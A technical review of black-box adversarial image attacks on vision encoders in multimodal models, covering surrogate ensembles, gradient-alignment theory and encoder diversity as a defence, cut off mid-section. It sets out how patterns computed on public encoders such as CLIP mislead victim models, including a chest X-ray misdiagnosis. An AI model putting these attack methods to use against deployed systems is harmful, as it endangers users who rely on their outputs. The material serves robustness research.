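# Unlike vision encoders as a defence against transferred adversarial images, and how ensembles of surrogate models erode it

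## Transferred adversarial images and defence by difference

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output. In images, the change is usually a pattern spread over the pixels, faint enough that a person overlooks it or attributes it to a poor camera. Attackers can often make such an image without access to the target model by building it on another model that they can inspect. This works when both models fail in the same way. An owner might therefore gain some protection by using a model unlike the ones attackers build on, though how much depends on what the attacker has available.

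*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI multimodal model (a language model joined to a component that processes images), to diagnose chest X-rays. It correctly diagnosed one X-ray as "lung opacity" with high confidence. When they added an adversarial pattern to the same X-ray, it answered "COVID-19", again with high confidence, and listed matching findings. They had computed the pattern on CLIP, a model that anyone can download, without consulting GPT-4.1.

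Attacks usually limit the change to an image with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A digital image stores each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. A common budget is 8/255, so no value may move by more than eight steps, about 3% of the range. Zhang and colleagues quote a budget of 8/255, but their figure is an average over the image. The background gets little more than a fifth of it, and the regions that matter most to the caption get more than 8/255. Their method therefore has some advantage in comparisons with attacks that hold every pixel to 8/255.

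In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, as in the X-ray case. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the weights of the victim (the model to be fooled) and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see neither and works on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the hidden one. Transfer is the success of an adversarial example on a model it was not built on. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

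### From pixels to an answer

In most open multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a projection layer converts those features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer from the converted features and the user's question.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, processes an image. Software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, computes a set of features for each patch. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "L" for large, and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the LLaVA-1.5 version, in which the square is 336 pixels wide and gives 24 rows of 24 patches. The projection layer maps the features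 of each patch to a visual token, a vector of the same length as the vectors that stand for words. This layer was a single matrix in the original LLaVA and is a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence, which the language model continues word by word.

The language model receives features from the vision encoder, not the pixels themselves. If an attacker can move the features of a dog photograph close to those of a ship, the language model will tend to produce a fluent description of a ship.

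LLaVA is also vulnerable because its image encoder is identical to the public CLIP encoder. Haotian Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout training. An attack built on CLIP ViT-L/14 and aimed at LLaVA counts as black-box because the attacker does not use the projection layer or the language model, but the attacker does have the exact encoder that processes the image.

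Other open models use other encoders. The list below is mostly the one that Zhang and colleagues give for their victims.

| Multimodal model | Vision encoder | Origin of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | the public CLIP model |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | a separately trained member of the CLIP family |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | its own line, begun from random weights |
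| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | begun from the weights of SigLIP |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own vision transformer | designed for images of varying resolution |

An encoder family is a group of encoders that share a training method and lineage, and the names in the middle column don't reliably show which family an encoder belongs to. MoonViT's training started from SigLIP, according to *MoonViT SO 400M*, the page for the encoder from its developer, Moonshot AI. SigLIP is a public encoder that learns from images and their captions much as CLIP does, but with a different loss function. The encoder in Keye-VL, another open model, also started from SigLIP weights, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025). InternViT has a better claim to independence because its original version, with six billion parameters, started from random weights, according to *InternVL* (2023). A smaller version with 300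 million parameters came later by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

Many attacks start from CLIP largely because it is convenient. Its weights are public, and its text encoder places sentences in the same numerical space as images, so an attacker can measure how well an image fits a sentence and push the image away from its true caption or towards a false one. The attacker can work on the encoder alone, without running a whole language model. Many victim models also contain CLIP or a close relative. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes joining a pretrained encoder of this sort to a pretrained language model as the common paradigm. Zhang and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for assuming that the victim's encoder was the same as the surrogate or very similar to it, which makes the attack look more effective.

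Model builders now have reason to move on from CLIP. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP 2 in the first nine places. Attackers can also switch to SigLIP 2 as a surrogate, since its weights are public too.

### One image against many models

An attacker who doubts that any one surrogate resembles the victim can use several. An ensemble attack optimises one image against all of them at once. Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in this way:

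minimise over x:  (1/T) Σ L(fᵢ(x), y),  for i = 1 to T,  subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image and x is the altered one that the attacker is searching for. The surrogates are f₁ to f_T, where T is the ensemble size, and fᵢ(x) is the output of surrogate i on the altered image. The target answer is y. The loss L is a number that is small when the output matches y and large when it does not; for classifiers it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to y. Σ adds up the T losses, and 1/T turns the sum into an average. The condition at the end is the budget. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference between the two images at any pixel value, which may not exceed ε.

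In practice, the attacker starts from the original image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this tens of times. When the surrogates are encoders instead of classifiers, fᵢ(x) is a set of features, y is the features of a target sentence or picture, and L measures the distance between the two. The untargeted version drops y and moves the features as far as possible from the original image's.

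The idea is about ten years old. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Yanpei Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) held out each of five image classifiers in turn as the victim and used the other four together as surrogates. Targeted examples built on a single classifier had almost never made another classifier output the chosen label, but many of those built on four surrogates did. Their formula averages the surrogates' probabilities before taking the logarithm, which is an important difference from the one above.

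Suppose two surrogates assign the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.455, which gives a fairly low 2016 loss of 0.79. The average of the two separate losses is 2.36, because the surrogate at 0.01 contributes a loss of 4.6. Averaging the losses therefore directs the attack towards whichever surrogate the image has not yet fooled, while averaging the probabilities lets the attack succeed on some and neglect others. The 2016 experiments support this, since some of the targeted images failed on classifiers that were in the ensemble.

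*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* argues that an image that fools every model in the ensemble is more likely to fool an additional model. This holds only to the extent that the additional model resembles the others. T is the number of models in the ensemble and doesn't measure how much they differ, so an attacker may learn little more about InternViT from ten versions of CLIP than from one.

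### Two defences and three attackers

"Defence by difference" can mean choosing a single vision encoder that is unlike the surrogates attackers are likely to use. It can also mean running a multi-encoder system, which processes the same image with several encoders or classifiers that are unlike one another and combines their outputs. Such systems already exist, though builders mostly use them to improve image understanding, not security. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) examines the roles that the separate encoders play in them.

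A single unlike encoder protects only while it differs from the models the attacker has, so the protection is lost once the attacker obtains that encoder or a similar one. A multi-encoder system depends on its encoders failing on different images, so that a pattern that misleads one leaves the others right. This protection could hold even if the attacker learns exactly which encoders are in use, but only if the system combines their outputs in a way that lets the correct ones prevail. If three classifiers vote, two correct ones can outvote one that fails. A language model that receives features from three encoders side by side has no such rule built in, and one corrupted set of features might be enough to mislead it. In that case, each added encoder gives the attacker another way in. Both arrangements differ from adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it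 resists them.

Each defence has to face three attackers.

The weakest attacker has one surrogate model, typically CLIP, and never queries the victim. Withstanding this attacker is the least demanding test of a defence, and the result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. An attacker targeting LLaVA, for example, can choose the same encoder that LLaVA uses.

A stronger attacker can use many varied surrogates, and a single encoder must then differ from all of them to serve as a defence. This gets harder each time someone publishes a new encoder. A victim encoder that is left out of the ensemble may also derive from one of the surrogates. Kimi-VL's MoonViT, for example, was initialised from SigLIP, so it is not independent of an ensemble that contains SigLIP.

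The strongest attacker has full access, meaning the weights and gradients of the defender's entire system. If the defender uses a single encoder, the attacker uses it as f₁ in the formula, with T equal to 1, and its difference from other encoders gives no protection. A multi-encoder system can still resist this attacker in principle. The attacker uses the defender's own encoders as f₁ to f_T and looks for one small change that misleads enough of them together, and the defence holds if no such change exists within the budget.

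A claim that diversity makes a system robust says very little until it names the arrangement and the attacker.

### What "unlike" can mean

Encoders can differ in architecture (network type, size and patch width), training data and training objective. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while Meta's DINOv2 learns from images without captions. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes training InternViT further inside a multimodal model, on next-word prediction.

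Vision encoders also differ in a fourth respect, the resolution of their input. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to one fixed square. InternVL3 cuts large images into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, according to *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), and the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that takes images at their native resolution. An attacker fits the adversarial pattern to the surrogate's pixel grid. If the victim's software then rescales the image or cuts it in different places, it may blur or break up the pattern before it reaches the encoder. This protection would not depend on what the victim's encoder has learned.

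These four usually vary together. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3 differ in the encoder's size, data, training history and handling of resolution, and also in the projection layer and language model. If an attack built on CLIP does worse on InternVL3, the comparison alone doesn't show which difference was responsible. Zhang and colleagues divide a successful attack into two stages. The pattern must first alter the features of the victim's encoder, and the altered features must then pass through the projection layer and the language model and still change the answer. Only a failure at the first stage is evidence that an unlike encoder protects the model.

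A company's new encoder can also have less in common with its predecessor than its name suggests. *MoonViT V2*, a third-party page about the encoder of Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, reports that the encoder started from random weights and was trained jointly with the language model. If that is right, it belongs to a different family from the first MoonViT, which is in the same family as SigLIP.

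### Counting a success

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim, but the test for success varies widely between studies. For targeted attacks on multimodal models, Chuan Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether the victim's description mentioned the target object, and counted the attack as a failure if the image was visibly corrupted. For captions under untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues gave a judge model the clean image and the victim's caption of the altered one, and asked whether the caption could reasonably describe the image. In a check on 100 examples, pairs of judge models agreed between 84% and 98% of the time, which suggests the judgements are consistent, but the check involved no human judges. A 40% success rate is much harder to achieve on the first test than on the second.

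For classification, Zhang and colleagues define success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one. The success rate on unaltered images should then be zero, but their table lists 54% for OpenFlamingo. The figures seem to include the model's ordinary mistakes, so the difference between the rates on attacked and unaltered images is more informative than the attacked rate alone.

Some experiments report a caption score instead, most often CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). CIDEr compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It breaks every caption into runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the collection, so "fire hydrant" counts for more than "next to the". The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted counts, averaged over the human captions and the four lengths and scaled up. Good captioning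 models can score above 100. A lower score after an attack means the attack did more damage.

CIDEr needs no judge model, but it measures shared wording rather than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues avoided scores based on word overlap because one image has many valid descriptions, and a correct caption in unusual words can score badly. A fall in CIDEr may mean that the victim model described the wrong object, or only that it described the right one more vaguely.

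## What theory predicts about unlike encoders and growing ensembles

Choosing an unlike encoder helps only if whatever makes adversarial examples transfer does not apply to that encoder. A pattern computed on CLIP often misleads a network with different weights that another company built, though there is no obvious reason why it should. Most theoretical accounts of this transfer start from the models' gradients.

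### Aligned gradients

An image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A model's gradient at that point gives the direction in which a small step raises the loss on the right answer fastest, and an untargeted black-box attacker follows the surrogate's gradient in place of the victim's. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change to ε, the effect is roughly

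change in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the victim's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way. It is 0 when they are at right angles, and the attacker's step then does almost nothing to the victim. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen answer instead, with the same geometry. A limit on each pixel, such as 8/255, gives a slightly different formula in which alignment plays the same part. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use this cosine as a cheap stand-in for the overlap between the sets of changes that fool two models.

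Small cosines can matter a great deal here. The square image that LLaVA-1.5 processes has 338,688 pixel values, and a cosine of 0.1 is more than fifty times the typical cosine between two random directions in a space that large, which is about 0.002.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an upper bound on the success of a transferred attack from a linear approximation of this kind. Besides alignment, they name two factors, the size of the victim's gradient (‖g‖ in the formula) and the variance of the surrogate's loss. On a complicated surrogate with a jagged loss, the attack can settle in a local optimum that exists only in that model, and the image may then fail even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates therefore often work better. The experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware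 and faces, with classifiers from logistic regression to convolutional networks, so they support the general mechanism but include nothing like a modern vision encoder.

The size of the victim's gradient complicates any test of unlike encoders. A victim with small gradients resists every attack, including one computed on its own weights. If adversarial images made with CLIP fail on a new encoder, that encoder may be unlike CLIP, or it may be hard to fool with any attack. A white-box attack on the new encoder would help distinguish these explanations.

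### Fragile features that models share

Gradients of separately trained models could align because the models learned the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their account, image datasets contain many faint patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained for accuracy uses them, and a second classifier trained on similar data picks up many of the same ones.

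In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the results looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images recognised ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the adversarial changes must have carried information about the classes. Across several architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images also tended to be fooled more often by transferred attacks.

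If this explanation is right, an encoder's training data and objective should affect transfer more than its network type. Replacing CLIP's transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same captions should add little protection, while switching to an encoder trained on different data with a different objective should add more.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. Using a CLIP model with a vision transformer as the surrogate, they computed adversarial patterns from a real photograph, from random noise and from the average image of a dataset, then added each pattern to real photographs. All three kinds worked on the surrogate. The patterns from noise and from the average image weakened more on ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models outside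 the CLIP family, than on a CLIP model with a convolutional network. For those patterns, the surrogate's gradients also had a higher cosine similarity to the convolutional CLIP's gradients than to those of ALBEF and TCL.

Patterns computed from the photograph aligned better with ALBEF and TCL than the other two kinds of pattern did. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of an attack direction depends on what the image shows and carries over to other families, while another part is specific to the surrogate and related models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison involves one surrogate and three victims and is used to motivate an attack that removes the second part. It does show that changing the architecture within a family can make less difference than it appears to.

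### Low similarity alone guarantees nothing

A gradient describes a model at a single image, but an attack moves some distance from that image. Two models' gradients may be at right angles at the original image and line up a few steps later. This can happen less in smoother models, whose gradients turn more slowly as the image changes.

*TRS* (2021) contains the standard bounds on this. For a targeted attack that succeeds on a surrogate F, the probability that it also succeeds on a victim G is at most

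(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

provided the denominator is positive. The two ξ are the models' average losses on unaltered images. ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on any unaltered image, so it measures how far both models start from the wrong answer at their weakest. B is a ceiling on the length of the gradients, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and labels. β is the fastest rate at which either gradient can change, so a small β means a smooth model.

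Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Let both average losses be 0.1, ℓ_min be 5 and εB be 2.4, and assume at first that the models are perfectly smooth (β = 0). If the gradients point in the same direction for some input (S = 1), the bound is 1.0, so every attack could transfer. If the gradients are always at least 90° apart (S = 0), the bound is 0.22, so at least 78% of attacks must fail to transfer. Now make the models less smooth, with βε² = 0.8, and keep S at 0. The bound rises to 1.9, and because no probability exceeds 1, it no longer guarantees any benefit from dissimilar gradients.

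A drawing in *TRS* gives the intuition by showing the boundary where each classifier changes its answer as a wavy line. The two lines can run arbitrarily close together while their waves cross at right angles almost everywhere. The classifiers' gradients then look unrelated at any point, but a step that crosses one line nearly always crosses the other.

The paper's experiments support this. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a group of classifiers trained only for low cosine similarity between their gradients had 0% accuracy under a common white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 of the pixel range. A group also trained for smoothness had 50.5%. Smooth models also resist attack individually, so reduced transfer can't explain the whole difference.

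This leaves an owner who picks an off-the-shelf encoder without a guarantee. Developers generally train encoders for accuracy, with no penalty that would keep β small. S is also a worst case over all inputs, so a single image on which the gradients align can raise it, and a low average cosine between CLIP and another encoder can't replace it in the formula. *TRS* also proves a lower bound, under which smooth models with similar gradients must share many adversarial examples. Attacks are therefore likely to transfer to an encoder related to the surrogate. For an unrelated encoder the lower bound is weak, but that doesn't rule out transfer.

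Smoothness can also help the attacker when the surrogates are smooth. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links transfer from an ensemble to how flat the surrogates' losses are around the adversarial image and how close the image lies to each surrogate's own optimum. Flatness plausibly helps because the low region of the victim's loss will be in a slightly different place. After such a shift, an image in the middle of a wide low region is more likely to remain inside it than an image in a narrow one.

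### A worked illustration of growing ensembles

A simplified calculation shows what extra surrogates can and can't do. It is an illustration with made-up cosines, not a measurement. Suppose every surrogate's gradient has length 1, any two surrogates have a cosine of ρ with each other, and the victim has a cosine of r with each of them. The attacker averages T gradients. The average has the cosine

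r · √(T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ))

with the victim's gradient. The formula follows from two facts. Averaging leaves the overlap with the victim at r, whatever T is. But it shortens the gradient, because the surrogates partly disagree and their disagreements cancel. The attacker then scales the shortened gradient back up to the full budget, and a larger share of the budget goes into what the surrogates have in common.

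Let ρ be 0.3 for encoders of one family and let encoders of different families have a cosine of 0.1.

| Surrogates and victim | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates from one family, victim from the same family | 0.300 | 0.435 | 0.512 | 0.548 |
| Surrogates from one family, victim from another | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.183 |
| Every surrogate from a different family, victim from yet another | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.316 |

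With surrogates from one family, the unlike victim's cosine stays at a third of the related victim's however many the attacker adds, but the gap in attack success rates can still close. Suppose an attack succeeds once the cosine reaches 0.15. In the linear formula, this describes a victim that a white-box attack could defeat with 15% of the budget. One surrogate is then enough to defeat the related victim, while the unlike victim takes five, which bring its cosine to 0.151. With five or more, the attack always succeeds against both victims, so the measured gap is zero even though the encoders are no more alike than before.

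In theory, adding surrogates raises the attacker's cosine towards a ceiling, and an unlike encoder still resists the attack if the victim's threshold lies above that ceiling. For example, if success needed a cosine of 0.2, no number of surrogates from one family would be enough, because their cosine never exceeds 0.183. Seven surrogates from seven families would succeed with a cosine of 0.209, even with none of them related to the victim.

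Including one surrogate related to the victim helps an attacker more than adding more surrogates from another family. Suppose one of four surrogates from the same family is replaced with an encoder that has a cosine of 0.3 with the victim and 0.1 with the other three surrogates. The average then has a cosine of 0.237 with the victim, which is higher than any number of the original surrogates could reach. The related encoder alone would give 0.300, so an attacker who knew which surrogate it was would drop the others. An attacker who doesn't know can use the ensemble to avoid the risk of picking the wrong one.

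The fraction under the square root is the number of wholly unrelated surrogates that would do as well as the actual T. At ρ = 0.3, sixteen surrogates do as well as 2.9 unrelated ones, and this number approaches 3.3 as T grows without limit.

We can treat each gradient as the sum of a part shared by all encoders, a part shared by its family and a part of its own. Given the cosines above, these parts make up 10%, 20% and 70% of its squared length, respectively. Averaging gradients within one family removes the individual parts but keeps the family part, which caps the cosine with a gradient from another family at 0.183. Averaging across families removes both and leaves only the part shared by all encoders.

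Real attacks depart from this picture because surrogates' gradients differ in length and the attacker recomputes them at every step. The cosines at the original image therefore describe only the start of an attack. In early experiments, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the gradient of their ensemble was almost at right angles to the gradient of each member, and that targeted images made in a single step on the ensemble transferred no better than those made on one model. Their successful targeted images came from a longer search. A low cosine at the start is thus weak evidence that an attacker who takes many steps will fail.

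### What the convergence theorem proves

Chuan Liu and colleagues treat the growth of an ensemble as a sampling problem. They imagine a population of models from which the attacker draws T surrogates at random. Let x̂ be the image with the lowest average loss on those T surrogates, and x* the ideal image with the lowest average loss L over the whole population. Their theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit:

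√T · (x̂ − x*) approaches a normal distribution centred on zero

T · (L(x̂) − L(x*)) approaches a fixed distribution

With T surrogates, the distance to the ideal image shrinks as 1/√T and the gap in loss shrinks as 1/T. Using four times as many surrogates therefore halves the distance and cuts the gap to a quarter.

The proof uses a standard statistical argument. The ensemble's average gradient is zero at x̂ and the population's is zero at x*, because each image minimizes the corresponding average loss. The researchers expand the ensemble's gradient around x* to write the distance between the two images in terms of the ensemble's gradient and curvature at x*. That gradient is an average over T random models, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with a spread that shrinks as 1/√T. The distance shrinks at the same rate. The loss gap is roughly the curvature times the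 squared distance, so it shrinks as 1/T.

The illustration above behaves in much the same way. With surrogates from one family, the unlike victim's cosine is 0.012 below its ceiling at T = 16 and 0.003 below it at T = 64. But an owner needs to know how high the ceiling is, and can't infer that from how quickly the cosine approaches it.

The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from one population, but attackers use whatever models they can download, and these may share an architecture or training data. The 64 classifiers in the paper's main experiment include eight RegNets, seven VGG networks and five ResNets, and seven of the 12 CLIP-type encoders in its later experiments were trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B. The researchers didn't choose the main experiment's victims at random either, but picked architectures that differed from the surrogates. They acknowledge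 that their models don't strictly meet the assumption, and they call the theorems a sign of convergence that is not directly related to the curve they measured, in which success rises with the logarithm of T.

Even with perfect sampling, the result concerns the average loss over the population. Suppose 95% of the population resembles CLIP and 5% doesn't, and that the ideal image, x*, has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 6 on the minority. The average loss is only about 0.4, yet a victim from the minority still gives the right answer. Drawing more surrogates brings the attacker closer to x*, but x* itself fails on that victim. Averaging losses does favour changes that help fool the remaining models, but only those in the population. If nobody has published an encoder like the victim, the population of available surrogates gives it no weight.

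The theorem also assumes that the average gradient is zero at the minimum, which is true when the minimum lies inside the permitted region. But an adversarial image usually presses against the limit. At many pixels the loss is still falling when the change reaches ε, so the gradient there isn't zero. Once the ensemble is large enough to get the direction right at such a pixel, the ensemble's best value and the population's are both at the edge, and the error there disappears instead of shrinking as 1/√T. The image can still converge, perhaps faster than the theorem predicts, but the normal distribution no longer describes the error. The theorem further assumes that x̂ approaches x* and that the attacker finds x̂ exactly, whereas the attack in the paper takes 40 steps on a loss with many local minima.

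For cross-entropy, Chuan Liu and colleagues go on to a simpler formula that contains a mistake. It relies on the claim that the covariance of the surrogates' gradients at x* equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average loss. They state this equality without deriving it. A similar equality is well known in statistics, but there the model is fixed and the labels are random, drawn from the model's own probabilities. Here the label is fixed and the models vary. Write p for the probability that a model gives the target. The second derivative of −log p is

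(∇p)(∇p)ᵀ/p² − ∇²p/p

The first term averages to the covariance because the mean gradient at x* is zero, so the equality requires the second term to average to zero. It does when the labels are random, because the probabilities of all labels add up to 1, but it need not when the target is fixed and the models vary.

A small counterexample confirms this. Suppose the image is a single number x and two models are equally common. One gives the target a probability of σ(2x) and the other σ(−x), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The average loss is lowest near x = 0.42, where the variance of the gradients is 0.36 and the curvature is 0.54. The general theorem gives an average loss gap of about 0.34/T here, and the simplified version gives 0.50/T, so the simplified version has the right 1/T rate but the wrong constant.

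The simplified formula would be of little use even if it were right. It puts the average gap at D/2T, where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. The paper's images are 224 pixels square, so D is 150,528, and the predicted gap with 64 surrogates is 1,176. The losses in the experiments usually lie between 0 and 10. The predicted gap falls below 1 only with more than 75,000 surrogates, so the formula can't explain gains that appear with a few dozen.

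### Variety and complexity in the surrogate set

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which surrogates an attacker should choose and how many. It considers untargeted attacks, where a high loss is a success. It defines an image's transferability error as the highest average loss that any image within the budget could reach over a population of models, minus the average loss that the image itself reaches over that population.

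With a squared loss, they split the average loss into two parts:

average loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Since both reduce the transferability error, they advise attackers to pick surrogates that are strong and diverse. The split uses the same algebra that separates bias from variance in statistics, and it doesn't fully support this advice, because the variance is taken over the whole population of models, which the attacker doesn't choose. The formula can also be written for the chosen surrogates, but then it describes the loss on those surrogates and not on a hidden victim model.

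An image can also have a higher average squared loss while fooling fewer models. Suppose the right answer is +1 and a model is fooled when its output is negative. One image makes two models output −1 and −1, for losses of 4 and 4. Another makes them output −3 and +1, for losses of 16 and 0. The first image fools both models and the second fools only one, but the second has the higher average loss, 8 against 4, and all of the difference comes from the diversity term.

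The paper's other main result, an upper bound on the transferability error, is more informative about dependence between surrogates. The bound has two terms. The first measures complexity, meaning how well the surrogates' losses can be made to follow a random sequence of plus and minus signs. For simple feed-forward networks, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on this term that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, and rises with the size of the networks' weights. The second term also contains 1/√N, multiplied by a factor that grows with the statistical dependence among the surrogates. Three recommendations follow from the bound: using more surrogates, making them less dependent on one another, and preferring simpler ones when the attack overfits.

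Dependence between surrogates can cancel the benefit of adding more of them. If all N surrogates are copies of one model, drawn from a pool of m equally likely models, the dependence factor grows fast enough to offset the growth in N, and the second term levels off at a constant instead of shrinking to zero. This agrees with the cosine illustration, where adding similar surrogates soon stops helping.

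The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. Even for fully independent surrogates and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until N passes 91. The paper's experiments use at most 18 surrogates at once. The bound can suggest the direction of each factor's effect, but not how much an ensemble of realistic size gains.

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas with 54 small networks on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, using a separately trained ResNet-18 as the victim. Attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates. Diversity, measured as output variance, contributed little, being about ten times smaller than the loss in one set of experiments and about a hundred times smaller on CIFAR-10 in another. This is weak evidence against the value of varied surrogates, because output variance is a poor measure of whether models come from different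 families. The researchers also added plain feed-forward networks first and convolutional ones later, so the number and variety of surrogates grew together, and the later additions were more similar in architecture to the convolutional victim.

Their main setting assumes that the surrogates and victim share a parameter space, which roughly means they are one kind of network with different weights. An unlike encoder breaks that assumption. They note that the theorem still applies if one redefines the space to include both kinds of model, but that again raises the question of how much weight the population gives to models like the victim.

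In this literature, "similarity" can refer to the surrogates' similarity to the victim (r in the illustration), which helps the attacker, or to their similarity to each other (ρ), which hinders the attacker by making each added surrogate redundant. The best ensemble for an attacker has surrogates that differ from each other but are each a little similar to the victim.

### If encoders are growing alike

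So far r has been a fixed number, but it may be rising as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that large models are converging on the same representation of the world, meaning that they increasingly treat the same inputs as similar. They compared many vision models and found that the more capable ones agreed with each other more. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, though this agreement was still low on an absolute scale. They argued that a model has fewer ways to succeed when it must handle many tasks and much data, and that all successful models end up describing the same reality.

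If encoders became more alike, using a different encoder would gradually protect less. Suppose the cosine between encoders of different families rose from 0.1 to 0.2 in the illustration. A victim with a threshold of 0.15, which used to withstand four surrogates from another family, would then be fooled by an attack built on just one, even if its owner had changed nothing and the attacker used the same method. Switching to a better encoder might even weaken the defence, if better encoders are more alike.

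Some evidence from attacks supports this. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that adversarial patterns look more like the target object as the ensemble grows. At 64/255, eight times the common budget, their patterns show antlers for deer, tyres for cars and cargo for ships. Such patterns no longer depend on a quirk of one encoder family, since any encoder that recognises antlers should respond to them. That would be the universal part of the gradient, which an encoder couldn't avoid without becoming worse at recognising things. However, the finding is based on inspecting selected pictures, and the clearest ones use a budget large enough for a person to notice the change.

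In 2026, Yu and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way, since part of the attack direction still transferred better within the CLIP family than outside it. But ALBEF and TCL are older models, so results from them reveal little about the newest encoders. Developers' choices can also make encoders more or less alike. Encoders that start from SigLIP's weights share features because of that common origin, whether or not the hypothesis is true, while others are trained from scratch.

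If encoders' representations converged, their gradients would not necessarily converge too. Huh and colleagues compared how models arrange ordinary inputs, but an adversarial pattern changes an image in directions along which ordinary photographs hardly ever vary. Two encoders can therefore represent every photograph alike and still respond differently to such a change. The argument by Ilyas and colleagues gives some reason to expect encoders to respond similarly there too, because fragile patterns also predict labels and large training collections overlap. Settling the question would require measuring gradient cosines and transfer between encoders of successive generations, while accounting for each victim's own robustness.

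## Experiments that keep the attack fixed and change the victim's encoder

To test whether an unlike encoder protects a model, a researcher can build adversarial images on one encoder and show them to several victims, some with the same encoder and some with a different one. Repeating this with each encoder as the surrogate gives a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. The diagonal cells record white-box attacks, because the surrogate and the victim are the same model, and the other cells record transfer. When transferred images fail against a victim, its diagonal cell helps to show whether the victim is unlike the surrogate or is hard to fool with any image.

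The measured transfer matrices are far from symmetric, so similarity between encoders cannot be the only factor in how well attacks transfer. If it were, adversarial images made with CLIP would harm another encoder about as much as images made with that encoder harm CLIP.

### Four encoders in the same LLaVA

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different vision encoders and tested how well adversarial images transfer between four of them. One uses the ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14, and another uses FARE, a version of CLIP adversarially trained in a way that keeps its features close to the original ones. The other two use AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders already adversarially trained on captioned web images and then on labelled photographs from ImageNet. FARE descends from CLIP, so these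 two form one group and the AdvXL encoders form another.

The attack was untargeted. It backpropagated the loss on the correct caption or answer through the whole surrogate LLaVA (the language model, the projection layer and the encoder) to the pixels.

Malik and colleagues use "ensemble attack" to mean a sequence of runs against the same LLaVA. The attack first targets several correct captions, then drops the images whose caption score has already fallen below a threshold and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. It involves only one model at a time, so T is always 1 in the notation used for ensemble attacks.

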